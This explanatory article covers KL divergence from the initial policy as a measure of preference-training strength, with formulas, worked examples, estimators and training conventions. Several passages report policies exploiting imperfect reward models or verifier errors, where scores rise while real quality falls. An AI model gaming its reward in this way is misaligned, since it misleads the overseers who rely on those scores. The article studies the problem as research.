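# KL divergence from the initial policy as a measure of preference-training strength

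## Preference training and the distance from the starting model

Researchers use KL divergence from the initial policy to measure how far preference training has moved a language model from its starting point. Preference training is any method that raises the probability of answers that people, or an automated judge in their place, rate as better. KL divergence is named after Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler, who introduced it in 1951 to compare two probability distributions.

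KL divergence can be applied to a language model because the model is a probability distribution. The model writes text in tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains by trial and reward, such a distribution is called a policy and usually written π. The initial policy, π0, is the model at the start of preference training.

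### The steps of preference training

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, taught a version of GPT-2 to continue stories in a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style. Their only guide to style was 5,000 human choices, each of the best among four continuations. Labellers then preferred the new model's text to the original model's in 88% of cases for cheerfulness and 86% for description. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the same method to GPT-3 and to instructions of every kind. The result was InstructGPT, and its sequence of steps became the standard one:

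1. The team built an initial policy. Labellers wrote examples of good answers, and supervised fine-tuning on about 13,000 prompts taught GPT-3 to imitate them.
2. Labellers ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, from best to worst.
3. The team trained a reward model on rankings for 33,000 prompts. A reward model is a second network that takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a single score, which should be higher for the answers people favour.
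4. The team optimised the policy against the reward model. The policy wrote answers to 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) shifted probability towards the high scorers.

Labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

Reward models commonly follow the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))), where r is the score. Under this formula, an answer that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of being preferred. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding the same constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change the probabilities.

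Direct methods skip the reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best known of them, DPO. It trains the policy on preference pairs until the preferred answer in each pair has gained probability, relative to π0, over the rejected one.

Preference training is now one stage among several. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes leading models that go through many rounds of training, including reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Direct methods are still widely used because they are simple, although Lambert judges them slightly weaker than reinforcement learning. Having more stages also makes it less obvious which model the KL divergence is measured from. In the book's chapter *Regularization*, Lambert notes that the reference is most often the instruction-tuned model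 but can be an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning. Two reports of "10 nats" may therefore measure divergence from different models.

### What the divergence measures

For a given prompt x, KL from the initial policy is

D(π||π0) = average of ( log π(y|x) − log π0(y|x) ), over answers y sampled from π.

Researchers average the KL divergence over prompts. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. The value is zero when the trained and initial policies are identical and positive otherwise.

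Suppose that a prompt has only two possible answers, and that training moves the model from a 20/80 split to an even one.

| Answer | Initial policy π0 | Trained policy π | log(π/π0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 50% | 0.916 |
| B | 80% | 50% | −0.470 |

The trained policy gives each answer half the time, so the average of the last column is 0.5 × 0.916 − 0.5 × 0.470, or about 0.22 nats.

KL divergence can also be expressed in terms of surprisal, the negative logarithm of an answer's probability, which is large for rare answers. Under the initial policy, A has a surprisal of 1.61 nats and B of 0.22. The trained policy produces A and B equally often, so its answers average 0.92 under the initial policy. They average 0.69 under the trained policy, because each answer still has only a one-half probability. The difference is again 0.22. KL from the initial policy is thus the average surprisal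 of the trained model's answers under the starting model, minus the part due to the trained model's own randomness.

KL values in practice are larger, because the log-ratios add up over all the tokens of an answer. Ziegler and colleagues trained a model for cheerful text to a KL of 10 nats on continuations of 24 tokens. At 10 nats, an answer sampled from the trained policy is, on geometric average, about 22,000 (e^10) times as probable under that policy as under the initial one.

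The order of the two policies matters. Averaging over answers from the initial policy instead gives the KL in the opposite direction, D(π0||π), which in the example is 0.2 × (−0.916) + 0.8 × 0.470, or about 0.19 nats. The difference between the two directions is small here but can be infinite. If training made the model give answer A every time, D(π||π0) would be log 5, about 1.61 nats, while D(π0||π) would be infinite, because the trained policy would assign zero probability to an answer that the initial policy gives 80% of the time. As Lambert explains, D(π||π0) is large when the trained policy puts substantial probability on answers that are unlikely under the initial policy. A large D(π0||π) means that the trained policy has almost stopped giving answers that the initial policy gives often.

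KL is not a distance in the ordinary sense because it can differ depending on the direction in which it is measured, although people in the field often speak of "KL distance". It also breaks the rule that a detour cannot be shorter than the direct route. If training continues until the model gives A 80% of the time and B 20%, the KL of this policy from the even split is 0.19 nats. The KL of the even split from the initial policy is 0.22 nats, so the two steps total 0.42 (added before rounding). The direct KL from the initial policy is 0.83 nats, about twice that total. Squared distances also break the rule, since the square of two metres is four, while the squares of two separate one-metre steps add up to only two. For that reason, many plots use the square root of KL, written d, and reward tends to rise in a nearly straight line against it.

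### The objective and its exact solution

Most preference training by reinforcement learning aims at high reward and a small departure from the start at once. The objective is to maximise

J(π) = average reward − λ D(π||π0),

where λ, the KL penalty coefficient, sets the price of moving away. In practice the trainer subtracts λ log(π(y|x)/π0(y|x)) from the reward of each sampled answer. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, point out that DPO has the same objective under the Bradley–Terry formula, although it never computes a separate reward.

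This problem has an exact solution, and a few lines of algebra lead to it. Leaving the prompt out of the notation, one can move the reward inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −λ × average of log( π(y) / (π0(y) exp(r(y)/λ)) ), over y sampled from π.

The denominator has the form of a distribution, except that its values need not add up to one. Let Z be their sum over all answers, and let

q(y) = π0(y) exp(r(y)/λ) / Z.

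Now q is a proper policy. Substituting it in gives

J(π) = λ log Z − λ D(π||q).

The first term does not depend on π. The second is a KL divergence, so it is never negative and is zero only when π equals q. The best policy is therefore q. Dandapanthula and colleagues call it an exponential tilt of the initial policy. It multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward, and Z rescales the results so that they sum to one.

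The last equation also implies that any other policy falls short of the maximum by exactly λ times its KL divergence from the tilted policy, as *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) makes explicit.

In the two-answer example, let A have reward 1 and B reward 0, and set λ to 0.72. The factor exp(1/0.72) is about 4, so the weights become 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 for A and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for B, an even split. The trained policy in the table is therefore the optimum for this reward and this λ. Its objective is 0.5 − 0.72 × 0.22, or 0.34. Staying at the initial policy yields 0.20, and always answering A yields −0.16 because the penalty exceeds the reward of 1. Halving λ squares the factor to about 16 and raises A's share in the optimal policy to 80%.

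A very large λ leaves the initial policy unchanged, and a λ near zero leaves only the highest-reward answers among those the initial policy can produce. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) adds that the tilted policies between these extremes achieve the best possible trade-off of reward against KL. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, maximises reward while keeping KL below a set limit. The solution is again a tilted policy, with λ chosen so that KL reaches the limit.

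DPO comes from solving the tilting formula for the reward, which gives r(y) = λ log(q(y)/π0(y)) + λ log Z. The λ log Z term is the same for both answers in a pair, so it cancels from the Bradley–Terry formula. This leaves an expression for human preferences in terms of two policies, which Rafailov and colleagues fit to the data.

Actual training only approximates the tilt. In an experiment where a sentiment classifier supplied a known reward, Ziegler and colleagues estimated the optimum by drawing many continuations from the initial policy and reweighting them. After two million training episodes, their policies still earned clearly less reward than the optimum at the same KL, though longer training closed most of the gap. Dandapanthula and colleagues describe the tilt as a simplifying assumption about what post-training produces.

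### The Bayesian reading

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, observe that the tilted policy has the form of a Bayesian posterior, with the initial policy as the prior and exp(r/λ) as the evidence. On this view, training approximates a posterior that the reward and λ have already fixed, so it can fail either because that posterior is the wrong target or because training doesn't reach it.

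They first argue for this reading by considering training without the penalty. The policy with the highest average reward then puts all its probability on the single best answer, or on several if they tie. Better exploration or a perfect reward function would not help, because a language model that can write only one text per prompt has lost the variety that made it useful. They also cite methods that minimise a divergence from a target distribution without reinforcement learning and work about as well. From this they conclude that the KL term explains the success of the standard recipe more than the pursuit of reward does.

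The mathematics of the optimum is undisputed, but the argument describes where training would end if it ran to completion, and practical runs stop earlier. Korbak and colleagues also concede that the Bayesian view does not explain why reward rises with the square root of KL, and that it offers little help in choosing settings such as λ.

### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling uses a reward model to improve answers without changing the language model. It draws n answers to a prompt from the initial policy, scores them with the reward model and keeps the highest-scoring one. The selected answers have their own distribution, so best-of-n is also a policy, and its KL divergence from the initial policy has an upper bound that depends only on n.

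With the two answers above and n = 3, the method returns A unless all three draws are B. It therefore returns A with probability 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, almost the same as the trained policy in the table. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, tested how best-of-n and reinforcement learning each respond to an imperfect reward model, using n as high as 60,000 for best-of-n. Whoever runs the model with this method must generate n answers for each one it returns.

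### Penalty and measurement

KL divergence from the initial policy can serve as a penalty in the training objective, weighted by λ, where it influences the policy that training produces. It can also be measured on an existing policy, whatever objective produced it. Studies of how strongly a model has been trained rely on this measurement.

Ziegler and colleagues gave several reasons for the KL penalty. It preserves variety in the answers and keeps the policy close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. In their story task, labellers judged only style, so the penalty also helped define a good answer by keeping the text coherent and on topic. Lambert reports that a KL penalty is still the most popular restraint of its kind in 2026.

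It is nonetheless optional. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set λ to 0.001. KL in their runs typically stayed below 100 nats, so the penalty took away less than a tenth of a point of reward, and they remarked that it "might actually be wholly unnecessary". They still measured KL throughout training and plotted reward against its square root. Gao and colleagues went further and set λ to zero in every reinforcement learning run except those that tested the penalty itself, while using KL as the horizontal axis of their main results. (PPO has a built-in restraint of its own, but it limits each step from a recent version of the policy, and only indirectly the total departure from π0.)

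*DAPO* (2025), a system for training models to reason at length, drops the KL penalty for a different reason. Long reasoning may require a policy far from the initial one, and the reward comes from checking final answers by rule, so there is no learned reward model that could become unreliable as the policy moves away from the data that model was trained on. The finished model still has a KL divergence from its initial policy, which anyone with both models can estimate.

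## Why researchers chose KL over training steps, penalty strength and reward score

Researchers first used KL in preference training as a safeguard, and within three years they were using it as the horizontal axis of their charts. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this safeguard, a penalty on a policy's KL, to optimal control theory, where Kappen and Todorov developed it in the mid-2000s. Natasha Jaques and colleagues applied it to music-generating models in 2017 and later to dialogue systems. Ziegler and colleagues followed their example in 2019.

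### From penalty to axis

The penalty left Ziegler and colleagues with a practical problem. Models trained with the same λ but different random seeds sometimes finished at quite different values of KL, which made them hard to compare. If one run earned more reward than another, its method might have been better, or its policy might simply have moved farther. Their remedy was to fix the KL and let λ vary. They chose a target and adjusted λ repeatedly during training:

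error = (KL − target) / target, limited to the range from −0.2 to 0.2

new λ = old λ × (1 + 0.1 × error)

With a target of 10 nats, a measured KL of 11 raises λ by 1%. A KL of 12 or more raises it by 2%, the maximum per update, so doubling λ takes at least about 35 updates. When KL is below the target, λ shrinks and the policy can move away from the initial policy more freely.

They set the target at 10 nats for cheerful text and 6 for descriptive text. In a third experiment, with a target of 8, they tested how many simulated human choices the method needs. Between 20,000 and 60,000 choices gave nearly as much reward as training on the true reward directly. Because all these runs had the same KL target, any differences in reward were unlikely to come from how far the policies had moved.

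The 2019 paper also contains an early version of the chart that later became standard. The chart plots reward against KL for a small model with a known reward. According to the caption, higher reward came "at the cost of less natural samples".

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) plotted human judgements of summaries against KL. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts, varying λ to produce policies from lightly to heavily optimised. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with those written by the posts' own writers. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but heavy optimisation made them worse than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with human preference. Although the researchers varied λ, they identified each policy by the KL it had reached, and refer to one as "the KL 250 model".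 Their summaries were meant to stay under 48 tokens, so 250 nats is more than 5 nats per token. In an appendix footnote, they state explicitly that KL from the supervised baseline can serve "as a distance metric".

In April 2022 Bai and colleagues plotted reward against the square root of KL and found that reward rose in a nearly straight line for much of training. They remarked that Stiennon and colleagues had not used these coordinates, though the earlier results show a similar relation. Researchers can use the line to estimate roughly how far a policy must move to reach a given reward.

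In October of that year, Gao and colleagues fitted formulas for gold reward as a function of d, which made KL the horizontal axis of a scaling law (a formula that predicts a result from a quantity such as model size or amount of training). They particularly needed this axis because their study included best-of-n sampling, which has a KL but no training steps or penalty strength λ.

### Training steps

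A step count is exact and easy to record, but a step has no standard size. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), a study of why preference training lengthens answers, one step used 64 answers. One step of *DAPO* uses 512 prompts with 16 answers each, or 8,192 answers, and splits them into 16 updates of the model. The learning rate, which scales every update, also varies. Ziegler and colleagues used twice the learning rate for their style tasks as for summarisation.

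Gao and colleagues found that, within a single run with no penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the step count, so doubling the steps roughly quadrupled KL and doubled d. KL behaves like a squared distance for small changes, so a policy that moved by about the same amount in about the same direction at each step would produce this pattern. If the updates pointed in random directions, they would partly cancel, and KL would grow only in proportion to the number of steps.

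In such a run, d is proportional to the step count, so the two carry the same information, but the constant of proportionality differs between runs. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a policy with 6 billion parameters had a lower KL than one with 1.2 billion after the same number of steps. At step 1,000, the two policies would therefore be at different distances from their starting points.

With a KL penalty, KL doesn't always keep rising as training continues. It levelled off at the larger penalty strengths (λ) that Gao and colleagues tried. *A Long Way to Go* reports that, with λ at 0.04, KL usually fell during the second half of training, because the policy had already learned to earn reward and the penalty was pulling it back towards the initial policy. A checkpoint from the middle of such a run can therefore have a higher KL than the finished model.

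KL isn't guaranteed to grow steadily without a penalty either. In *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training, Lambert shows a run on the open model OLMo-2 7B with the penalty strength λ set to zero. Over about a million episodes, the reward climbs, while KL rises at first and then fluctuates.

Whether this counts against KL depends on what a researcher wants to know. KL correctly shows how different a model has become, even when it falls, whereas the step count would mislead. But KL is an incomplete measure of how much optimisation the model has undergone. It measures a policy's distance from its start, not the effort spent choosing among the policies at that distance, and that effort was what made Ziegler and colleagues' longer runs better than their shorter ones. A study that reports only KL therefore omits information about optimisation that the step count, despite its faults, would have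 provided.

### Penalty strength

The coefficient λ is a setting, and Ziegler and colleagues' runs with different seeds had already shown that it doesn't determine the outcome. Published results also conflict on whether the penalty is needed. Bai and colleagues doubted that they needed theirs, with a λ of 0.001, but *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) reports that the penalty was critical to keeping PPO stable and allowed longer training. Its λ was 0.05, fifty times as large, and the answers improved while KL from the initial policy stayed close to zero.

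Some of this conflict may come from differences in reward units. λ is measured in reward points per nat, so its effect depends on how widely the reward model's scores are spread. The tilting formula contains reward and λ only as the ratio r/λ, so doubling both λ and every score leaves the best policy unchanged. In the earlier two-answer example, a reward of 2 with a λ of 1.44 gives the same even split as a reward of 1 with a λ of 0.72.

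Software mistakes can keep λ from having its intended effect even when the units agree. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) examines ways of computing the penalty's gradient, which determines how the penalty adjusts the model during training. One incorrect version does not enforce the penalty at all, so a team using it would report a positive λ but train as if λ were zero. The paper plots reward against sequence KL, the total over a whole answer, and the faulty version got the least reward for its KL at every setting of λ.

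Theory can also make two penalty schemes equal when practice does not. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares two ways of relaxing the penalty over several rounds of training:

- With reference resets, λ stays the same, and the policy from the end of one round becomes the reference for the next.
- With a schedule, the reference stays the same, and λ falls to λ/i in round i.

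If every round ran to completion, resetting the reference and lowering the penalty on a schedule would produce the same policy. Each reset round would multiply an answer's probability by exp(r/λ), apart from rescaling, so i rounds would multiply it by exp(ir/λ). A single penalty of λ/i, measured from the original reference, gives the same factor. In the experiment, the schedule did better than a constant λ but worse than the resets. The paper attributes this to resets keeping the policy near the region found to be good in the previous round, which a smaller λ does not do.

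λ has the advantage that experimenters can choose it in advance, whereas they learn a run's KL only by measuring it. Varying λ is therefore a convenient way to produce policies at different distances from the initial policy. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) varies λ to compare a new algorithm with PPO, then plots each finished policy's reward against its KL from the supervised model. The points do not form a smoothly rising curve, which the paper attributes to considerable random variation between runs. Measuring KL instead of relying on λ shows how far each policy moved, but the reward reached at that distance still varies by chance.

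Finally, λ is zero for every policy trained without a penalty, though in Gao and colleagues' main experiments these policies ranged from barely changed to badly overoptimised.

### Proxy reward

The reward model's score is the most direct alternative to KL because training raises it, but the policy can also learn to exploit it. Bai and colleagues tested for this by splitting their preference data in half and fitting a separate reward model to each half. They trained policies against one model and compared its scores with the other's. The scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used in training gave higher scores, so a point of its reward gained late in the run represented less improvement than one gained early.

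Reward models also have no common zero or unit. Ziegler and colleagues adjusted their scores to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on answers from the initial policy. Stiennon and colleagues set zero at the average score of the human-written summaries. Gao and colleagues set it at the average score of the initial policy and also rescaled each proxy to match the gold reward model's preferences. A score of 2 therefore means something different in each case. The rewards in *DAPO*, 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one, avoid this problem, but they have a maximum, so they cannot reflect any further change once a model solves every training problem.

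KL can be computed without a reward model, so policies trained against different reward models can be compared on the same axis. Gao and colleagues compared proxy reward models ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and a separate scale for each would have made the trends much harder to see. Stiennon and colleagues had solved a similar problem when comparing their reward models with ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with a reference summary. They used n, the number of samples in best-of-n, as the common scale. Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the answers, so the units of the scores don't matter. They tested selection by each measure for n up to 2,048, and summary quality peaked at a lower n with ROUGE than with the reward models, and at a considerably lower level.

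The evidence favours proxy reward when the reward model is fixed and the optimisation method changes. Stiennon and colleagues noticed that labellers judged summaries from PPO and best-of-n policies to be similar in quality when the policies had equal average reward, even though the PPO policy had the higher KL. Gao and colleagues found the same with a gold reward model in place of labellers. Their curves for reinforcement learning and best-of-n looked far more alike when they plotted gold reward against proxy reward than against KL. The curves still differed, since reinforcement learning began with a wider gap between proxy and gold reward and later reached a higher peak of gold reward.

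Gao and colleagues concluded that KL gives clean trends within any one method but should not be used to compare how much different methods have optimised. Two teams found this pattern, one with human labellers and one without, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of the synthetic setup. KL is the better axis when one algorithm is run against several reward models, while proxy reward is better when several algorithms are run against one reward model, as long as a separate measure of quality shows when the proxy has stopped being informative.

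### The convention in 2025 and 2026

Some developers have since stopped penalizing KL in training, which separates the penalty from the use of KL as a measurement. *DAPO*, an influential example from March 2025, dropped the penalty on the grounds that long reasoning takes a model far from its initial policy. The paper reports how its techniques, added one by one, raised the score on a mathematics competition from 30 to 50, but it does not measure the effect of removing the KL term. *GLM-5* (2026), the report on a large model for coding and agent work, explains just as briefly that the model's developers removed the term from reasoning training to speed up improvement.

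Other groups have measured the penalty's effect in such training, with mixed results. Lambert's lecture describes TMax, a recipe for training agents that work in a computer terminal. A small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered reward, and the final recipe set λ to zero. *PrAg-PO* (2026) reports a similar trade-off in mathematics, where a λ of 0.04 delayed collapse but kept accuracy well below that of the paper's own method.

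*ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains models to write database queries, found that keeping the penalty early in training helped. Without it, the entropy of the policy (the randomness of its choices) fell from about 0.40 to 0.10 in the first 40 steps, and accuracy soon stopped improving. A second run set the penalty strength λ to 0.005 for 40 steps, 0.001 for the next 40 and zero after that. Its accuracy kept rising well after the first run's had stalled. Some systems keep the penalty throughout training. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) used a λ of 0.1 for almost all its applications.

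These results suggest that the penalty is mainly useful for preserving variety early in reasoning training, though they come from different tasks and models. There are also theoretical reasons to be cautious about dropping it. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* points out that when λ is zero, the objective doesn't include the initial model, so nothing in it discourages the loss of older abilities. Programs that check answers can make errors, and *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves, for an idealised form of training, that a KL penalty limits how much the probability of exploiting these errors can change. The limit is useful only if the initial policy rarely exploited them, because the penalty doesn't affect whether that probability rises or falls.

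Much of the current effort goes into limiting a different kind of drift, between the copy of the model that generates answers and the copy that learns from them. In large systems, delays or software differences can make the two copies assign different probabilities to the same token. Lambert reports that in agent tasks of twenty or more turns, this mismatch makes training fail more than distance from the initial policy does. *GLM-5* ignores any token whose probabilities under the two copies differ by more than a factor of two. This rule keeps the copies close to each other but doesn't limit how far they move from π0. A "KL" in a recent training report may therefore refer to the gap between these copies, so a reader has to check which policy is the second argument.

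Researchers still measure KL from the initial policy even when they no longer penalise it. The OLMo-2 run in Lambert's lecture recorded it throughout with λ set to zero. Lambert adds that practitioners watch KL during training because a very large value usually means a bug or a broken model. Work on learned reward models also still reports results against KL. The 2026 comparison of resets and schedules, for example, compares methods by the gold reward they reach at a given KL. The recipes for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and K3 models include neither a KL penalty nor a reference policy, so anyone who wants to measure KL in this kind of training must run the initial model separately on the trained model's answers.

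## How KL is measured for trained models and for best-of-n sampling

A trained model can write too many different answers to list, so researchers estimate its KL from a sample of them. Best-of-n sampling needs a different method because it doesn't produce a trained network whose probabilities researchers could read.

### The procedure for a trained model

1. Choose a set of prompts.
2. Sample one or more answers to each prompt from the trained policy.
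3. Run both models over each answer and record the log-probability that each model gives to every token, given the prompt and the tokens before it.
4. For each token, subtract the initial policy's log-probability from the trained policy's, then add up the differences over the answer.
5. Average these sums over all answers and prompts.

Lambert gives the core of this procedure as a few lines of code. The initial model only scores existing text, which takes much less compute than generating it. Suppose the trained policy gives the three tokens of a short answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.4, and the initial policy gives them 0.25, 0.9 and 0.5. The differences in log probability are 0.69, 0 and −0.22, which sum to 0.47, so this answer contributes 0.47 nats.

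A single answer can contribute a negative amount to the KL estimate, so an estimate from a small sample can be negative, although the true KL never is. More data reduces the error, but more answers per prompt do not reduce the part that comes from the choice of prompts. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, derive an upper bound on the sampling error of the training objective, which includes the KL term. With one answer per prompt, half of this bound comes from the choice of prompts and half from the choice of answers. Unlimited answers to the same prompts would only halve the bound, as would four times as many prompts with one answer each.

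The answers must also come from the policy being measured. Training systems often compute KL on answers they have already generated, and some of these come from a slightly older copy of the model. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, correct for this by weighting each answer by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the older one. For a finished checkpoint, sampling new answers is simpler.

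### Three estimators

The log-ratio in step 4 is one of three common ways to estimate KL from a sampled answer or a single token. Schulman (2020) labels them k1, k2 and k3 in *Approximating KL Divergence*, a blog post that many training libraries follow. Here r is the initial policy's probability for the sample divided by the trained policy's. The table applies the three estimators to the earlier two-answer example, where training moved the model from a 20/80 split to an even one and the true KL is 0.223 nats.

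| Estimator | Formula | If the sample is A | If the sample is B | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | −log r | 0.916 | −0.470 | 0.223 | 0.693 |
| k2 | ½ (log r)² | 0.420 | 0.110 | 0.265 | 0.155 |
| k3 | r − 1 − log r | 0.316 | 0.130 | 0.223 | 0.093 |

k1 is unbiased, meaning that its average is exactly the KL, but it varies a great deal from sample to sample. k2 is never negative and varies less, but its average is slightly wrong. The bias is small when the two policies are close, because k2 and KL then have almost the same curvature.

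k3 adds r − 1 to k1. The average of r over answers from the trained policy is 1, provided that the trained policy can still produce everything the initial policy can, so the added term averages zero and introduces no bias. It tends to be low when k1 is high and high when k1 is low, which cancels much of the variation. k3 is also never negative, since log r is at most r − 1.

Schulman compared the estimators on pairs of normal distributions. At a true KL of 0.005, the standard deviation of k1 was 20 times the KL, compared with 1.42 times for k2 and k3, and the bias of k2 was only 0.2%. At a true KL of 0.5, the bias of k2 was 25%, and the standard deviations of k1, k2 and k3 were much closer together, at 2, 1.73 and 1.7 times the KL. Schulman concluded that k3 appeared to be strictly better than k2.

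This advantage can disappear when the policies are farther apart. Amini and colleagues used DPO to train a GPT-2 model to write positive film reviews, then drew 4,000 answers to each of 512 prompts. With one answer per prompt, k1 gave a KL of 6.76 nats with a standard deviation of 0.16, while k3 gave 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. The trained model occasionally wrote a negative review that was far more probable under the initial policy, which made r enormous. Amini and colleagues attribute k3's low average to numerical instability in computing r.

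The two results are compatible because they concern different sizes of KL. Schulman tested values that are typical of a single token, while Amini and colleagues applied k3 to whole answers. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) reports that training libraries usually apply the estimators to each token and add up the results. The sum of the k3 values is still an unbiased estimate of sequence KL, and r usually stays closer to 1 for a single token than for an answer of several hundred tokens. k1 is the safer choice for measuring the KL of a whole answer in one step.

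### Using the whole vocabulary

All three estimators use only the probability of the sampled token, but both models have already computed a probability for every token in the vocabulary at each position. Amini and colleagues use these probabilities to calculate the exact KL between the two next-token distributions at each position, then add up the results along the sampled answer. If training has moved a choice between two tokens from 20/80 to 50/50, that position contributes 0.223 nats whichever token the model samples, instead of 0.916 or −0.470.

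Statisticians call this technique Rao–Blackwellization. Amini and colleagues prove that the resulting estimate is unbiased and that its variance is never higher than that of k1. The estimate also cannot be negative, since every term is a KL divergence. In the film-review experiment it gave 6.76 with a standard deviation of 0.11, compared with 0.16 for k1. A researcher using k1 would need about twice as many answers to get the same standard deviation. Some variation remains because the earlier tokens of each answer are still sampled, and they determine which next-token distributions the method compares.

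The extra computation is small. *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* (Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues, 2025) used this version as the KL penalty when training an 11-billion-parameter Norwegian model, and describes the overhead as negligible. The main drawbacks are the extra storage and more complex code. Storing only the sampled tokens' log-probabilities is simpler, and Schulman considers that reasonable when KL is only a diagnostic.

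### Why a good estimate can give a wrong gradient

Several papers in 2025 showed that an estimator can give an accurate value of KL without giving an accurate gradient. An accurate value is enough for measuring KL, but a KL penalty requires an accurate gradient. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* pointed out in June that many open-source programs estimate KL, add the estimate to the loss (the quantity that training minimises) and differentiate it, which usually doesn't give the gradient of KL.

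A change in the policy affects KL by changing both the log-ratio of each answer and how often the policy gives that answer. Automatic differentiation treats the sampled answers as fixed, so it leaves out the second effect.

In the two-answer example, raising A's probability from 50% to 51% increases KL by about 0.014 nats. The slope at 50% is 1.386 nats per unit of probability, and the gradient of a correct penalty should equal it. If a program differentiates k1 instead, the slope is 2 for A's log-ratio and -2 for B's. Each answer makes up half of the sample, so the average is zero. The average is zero for any policy because probabilities sum to one. The initial policy's probabilities are constants, so they drop out of the derivative. Differentiating k1 therefore adds noise to the gradient but does not, on average, hold the policy near the initial one.

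The older method, used with PPO, subtracts k1, treated as a constant, from each answer's reward. Reinforcement learning then lowers the probability of answers with high log-ratios, which gives the correct gradient. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that differentiating k2 gives the same gradient on average, even though k2 is a biased estimate of the KL divergence. The proof treats the whole answer as a single choice and requires fresh samples from the current policy.

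The next table gives each method's slope in the two-answer example, where the correct value is 1.386. The last column gives results from Shah and colleagues, who trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on mathematics problems at several penalty strengths.

| Use of the estimator | Slope in the example | Training in Shah and colleagues' experiments |
|---|---|---|
| k1 subtracted from reward | 1.386 | Stable |
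| k1 differentiated as a loss | 0 | Often unstable |
| k2 differentiated as a loss | 1.386 | Not tested |
| k3 subtracted from reward | 0.186 | Partial or complete collapse |
| k3 differentiated as a loss | 1.200 | Stable |

GRPO, an algorithm that DeepSeek introduced and that became widespread in reasoning training, differentiates k3. In this example, the resulting slope of 1.2 is exactly that of the opposite-direction KL, D(π0||π). Shah and colleagues suggest that the method is stable because it consistently minimises a real divergence, though not the intended one. Liu and colleagues point out that it only weakly restrains a policy that has moved far towards an answer. As the answer becomes more probable than it was under the initial policy, the correct push back grows without limit, while the push from k3 levels off.

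In Shah and colleagues' tests, subtracting k1 from the reward produced better models than differentiating k3. For the Qwen model at a λ of 0.05, the average relative gains were 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions unlike the training problems. For the Llama model, they were 16% and 4%. Both methods used the same λ, but a given λ restrains the model by different amounts in each, so part of the difference may come from the strength of the restraint rather than its direction.

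Liu and colleagues also trained a small mathematics model with k1 as a differentiated loss and a λ of 0.5, and its training curves nearly matched those of a run with no penalty. The logged KL of such a run can still be accurate, because the mistake affects the training but not the measurement.

### Choices that change the reported number

Answer length has the largest effect on many reported KL values. At 0.1 nats per token, sequence KL is 5 nats for a 50-token answer and 30 nats for a 300-token one. Ziegler and colleagues' target of 10 nats over 24 tokens is about 0.42 nats per token, which would give 125 nats over 300 tokens. Since preference training often lengthens answers, sequence KL can rise during a run while per-token KL stays the same. A limit on answer length also limits how many tokens can add to sequence KL.

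Per-token KL is ambiguous because it can be averaged in two ways. Suppose one answer has 10 tokens and a log-ratio of 3 nats, and another has 90 tokens and a log-ratio of 2 nats. Dividing the total log-ratio by the total number of tokens gives 0.05 nats per token. Averaging the two answers' per-token rates gives 0.16, because the short answer then counts as much as the long one.

The measured KL depends on the choice of prompts because training changes the answers to some prompts more than others. If a model's KL is 40 nats on 5% of prompts and 0.1 on the rest, the average is 2.1 nats, which is far from the value for either group. A test set with twice the share of strongly affected prompts would give almost twice the KL for the same model.

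Sampling temperature controls how random a model's choices are. A temperature below 1 shifts probability towards the tokens that are already most likely. At temperature 1, the policy that gives A 80% of the time has a KL of 0.83 nats from an initial policy that gives A 20% of the time. If a researcher samples at temperature 0.5 but scores the answers with the probabilities for temperature 1, the result is 1.22 nats, which is not the KL between the two policies at either temperature. Using temperature 0.5 for both policies, in both sampling and scoring, gives a KL of 2.45 nats.

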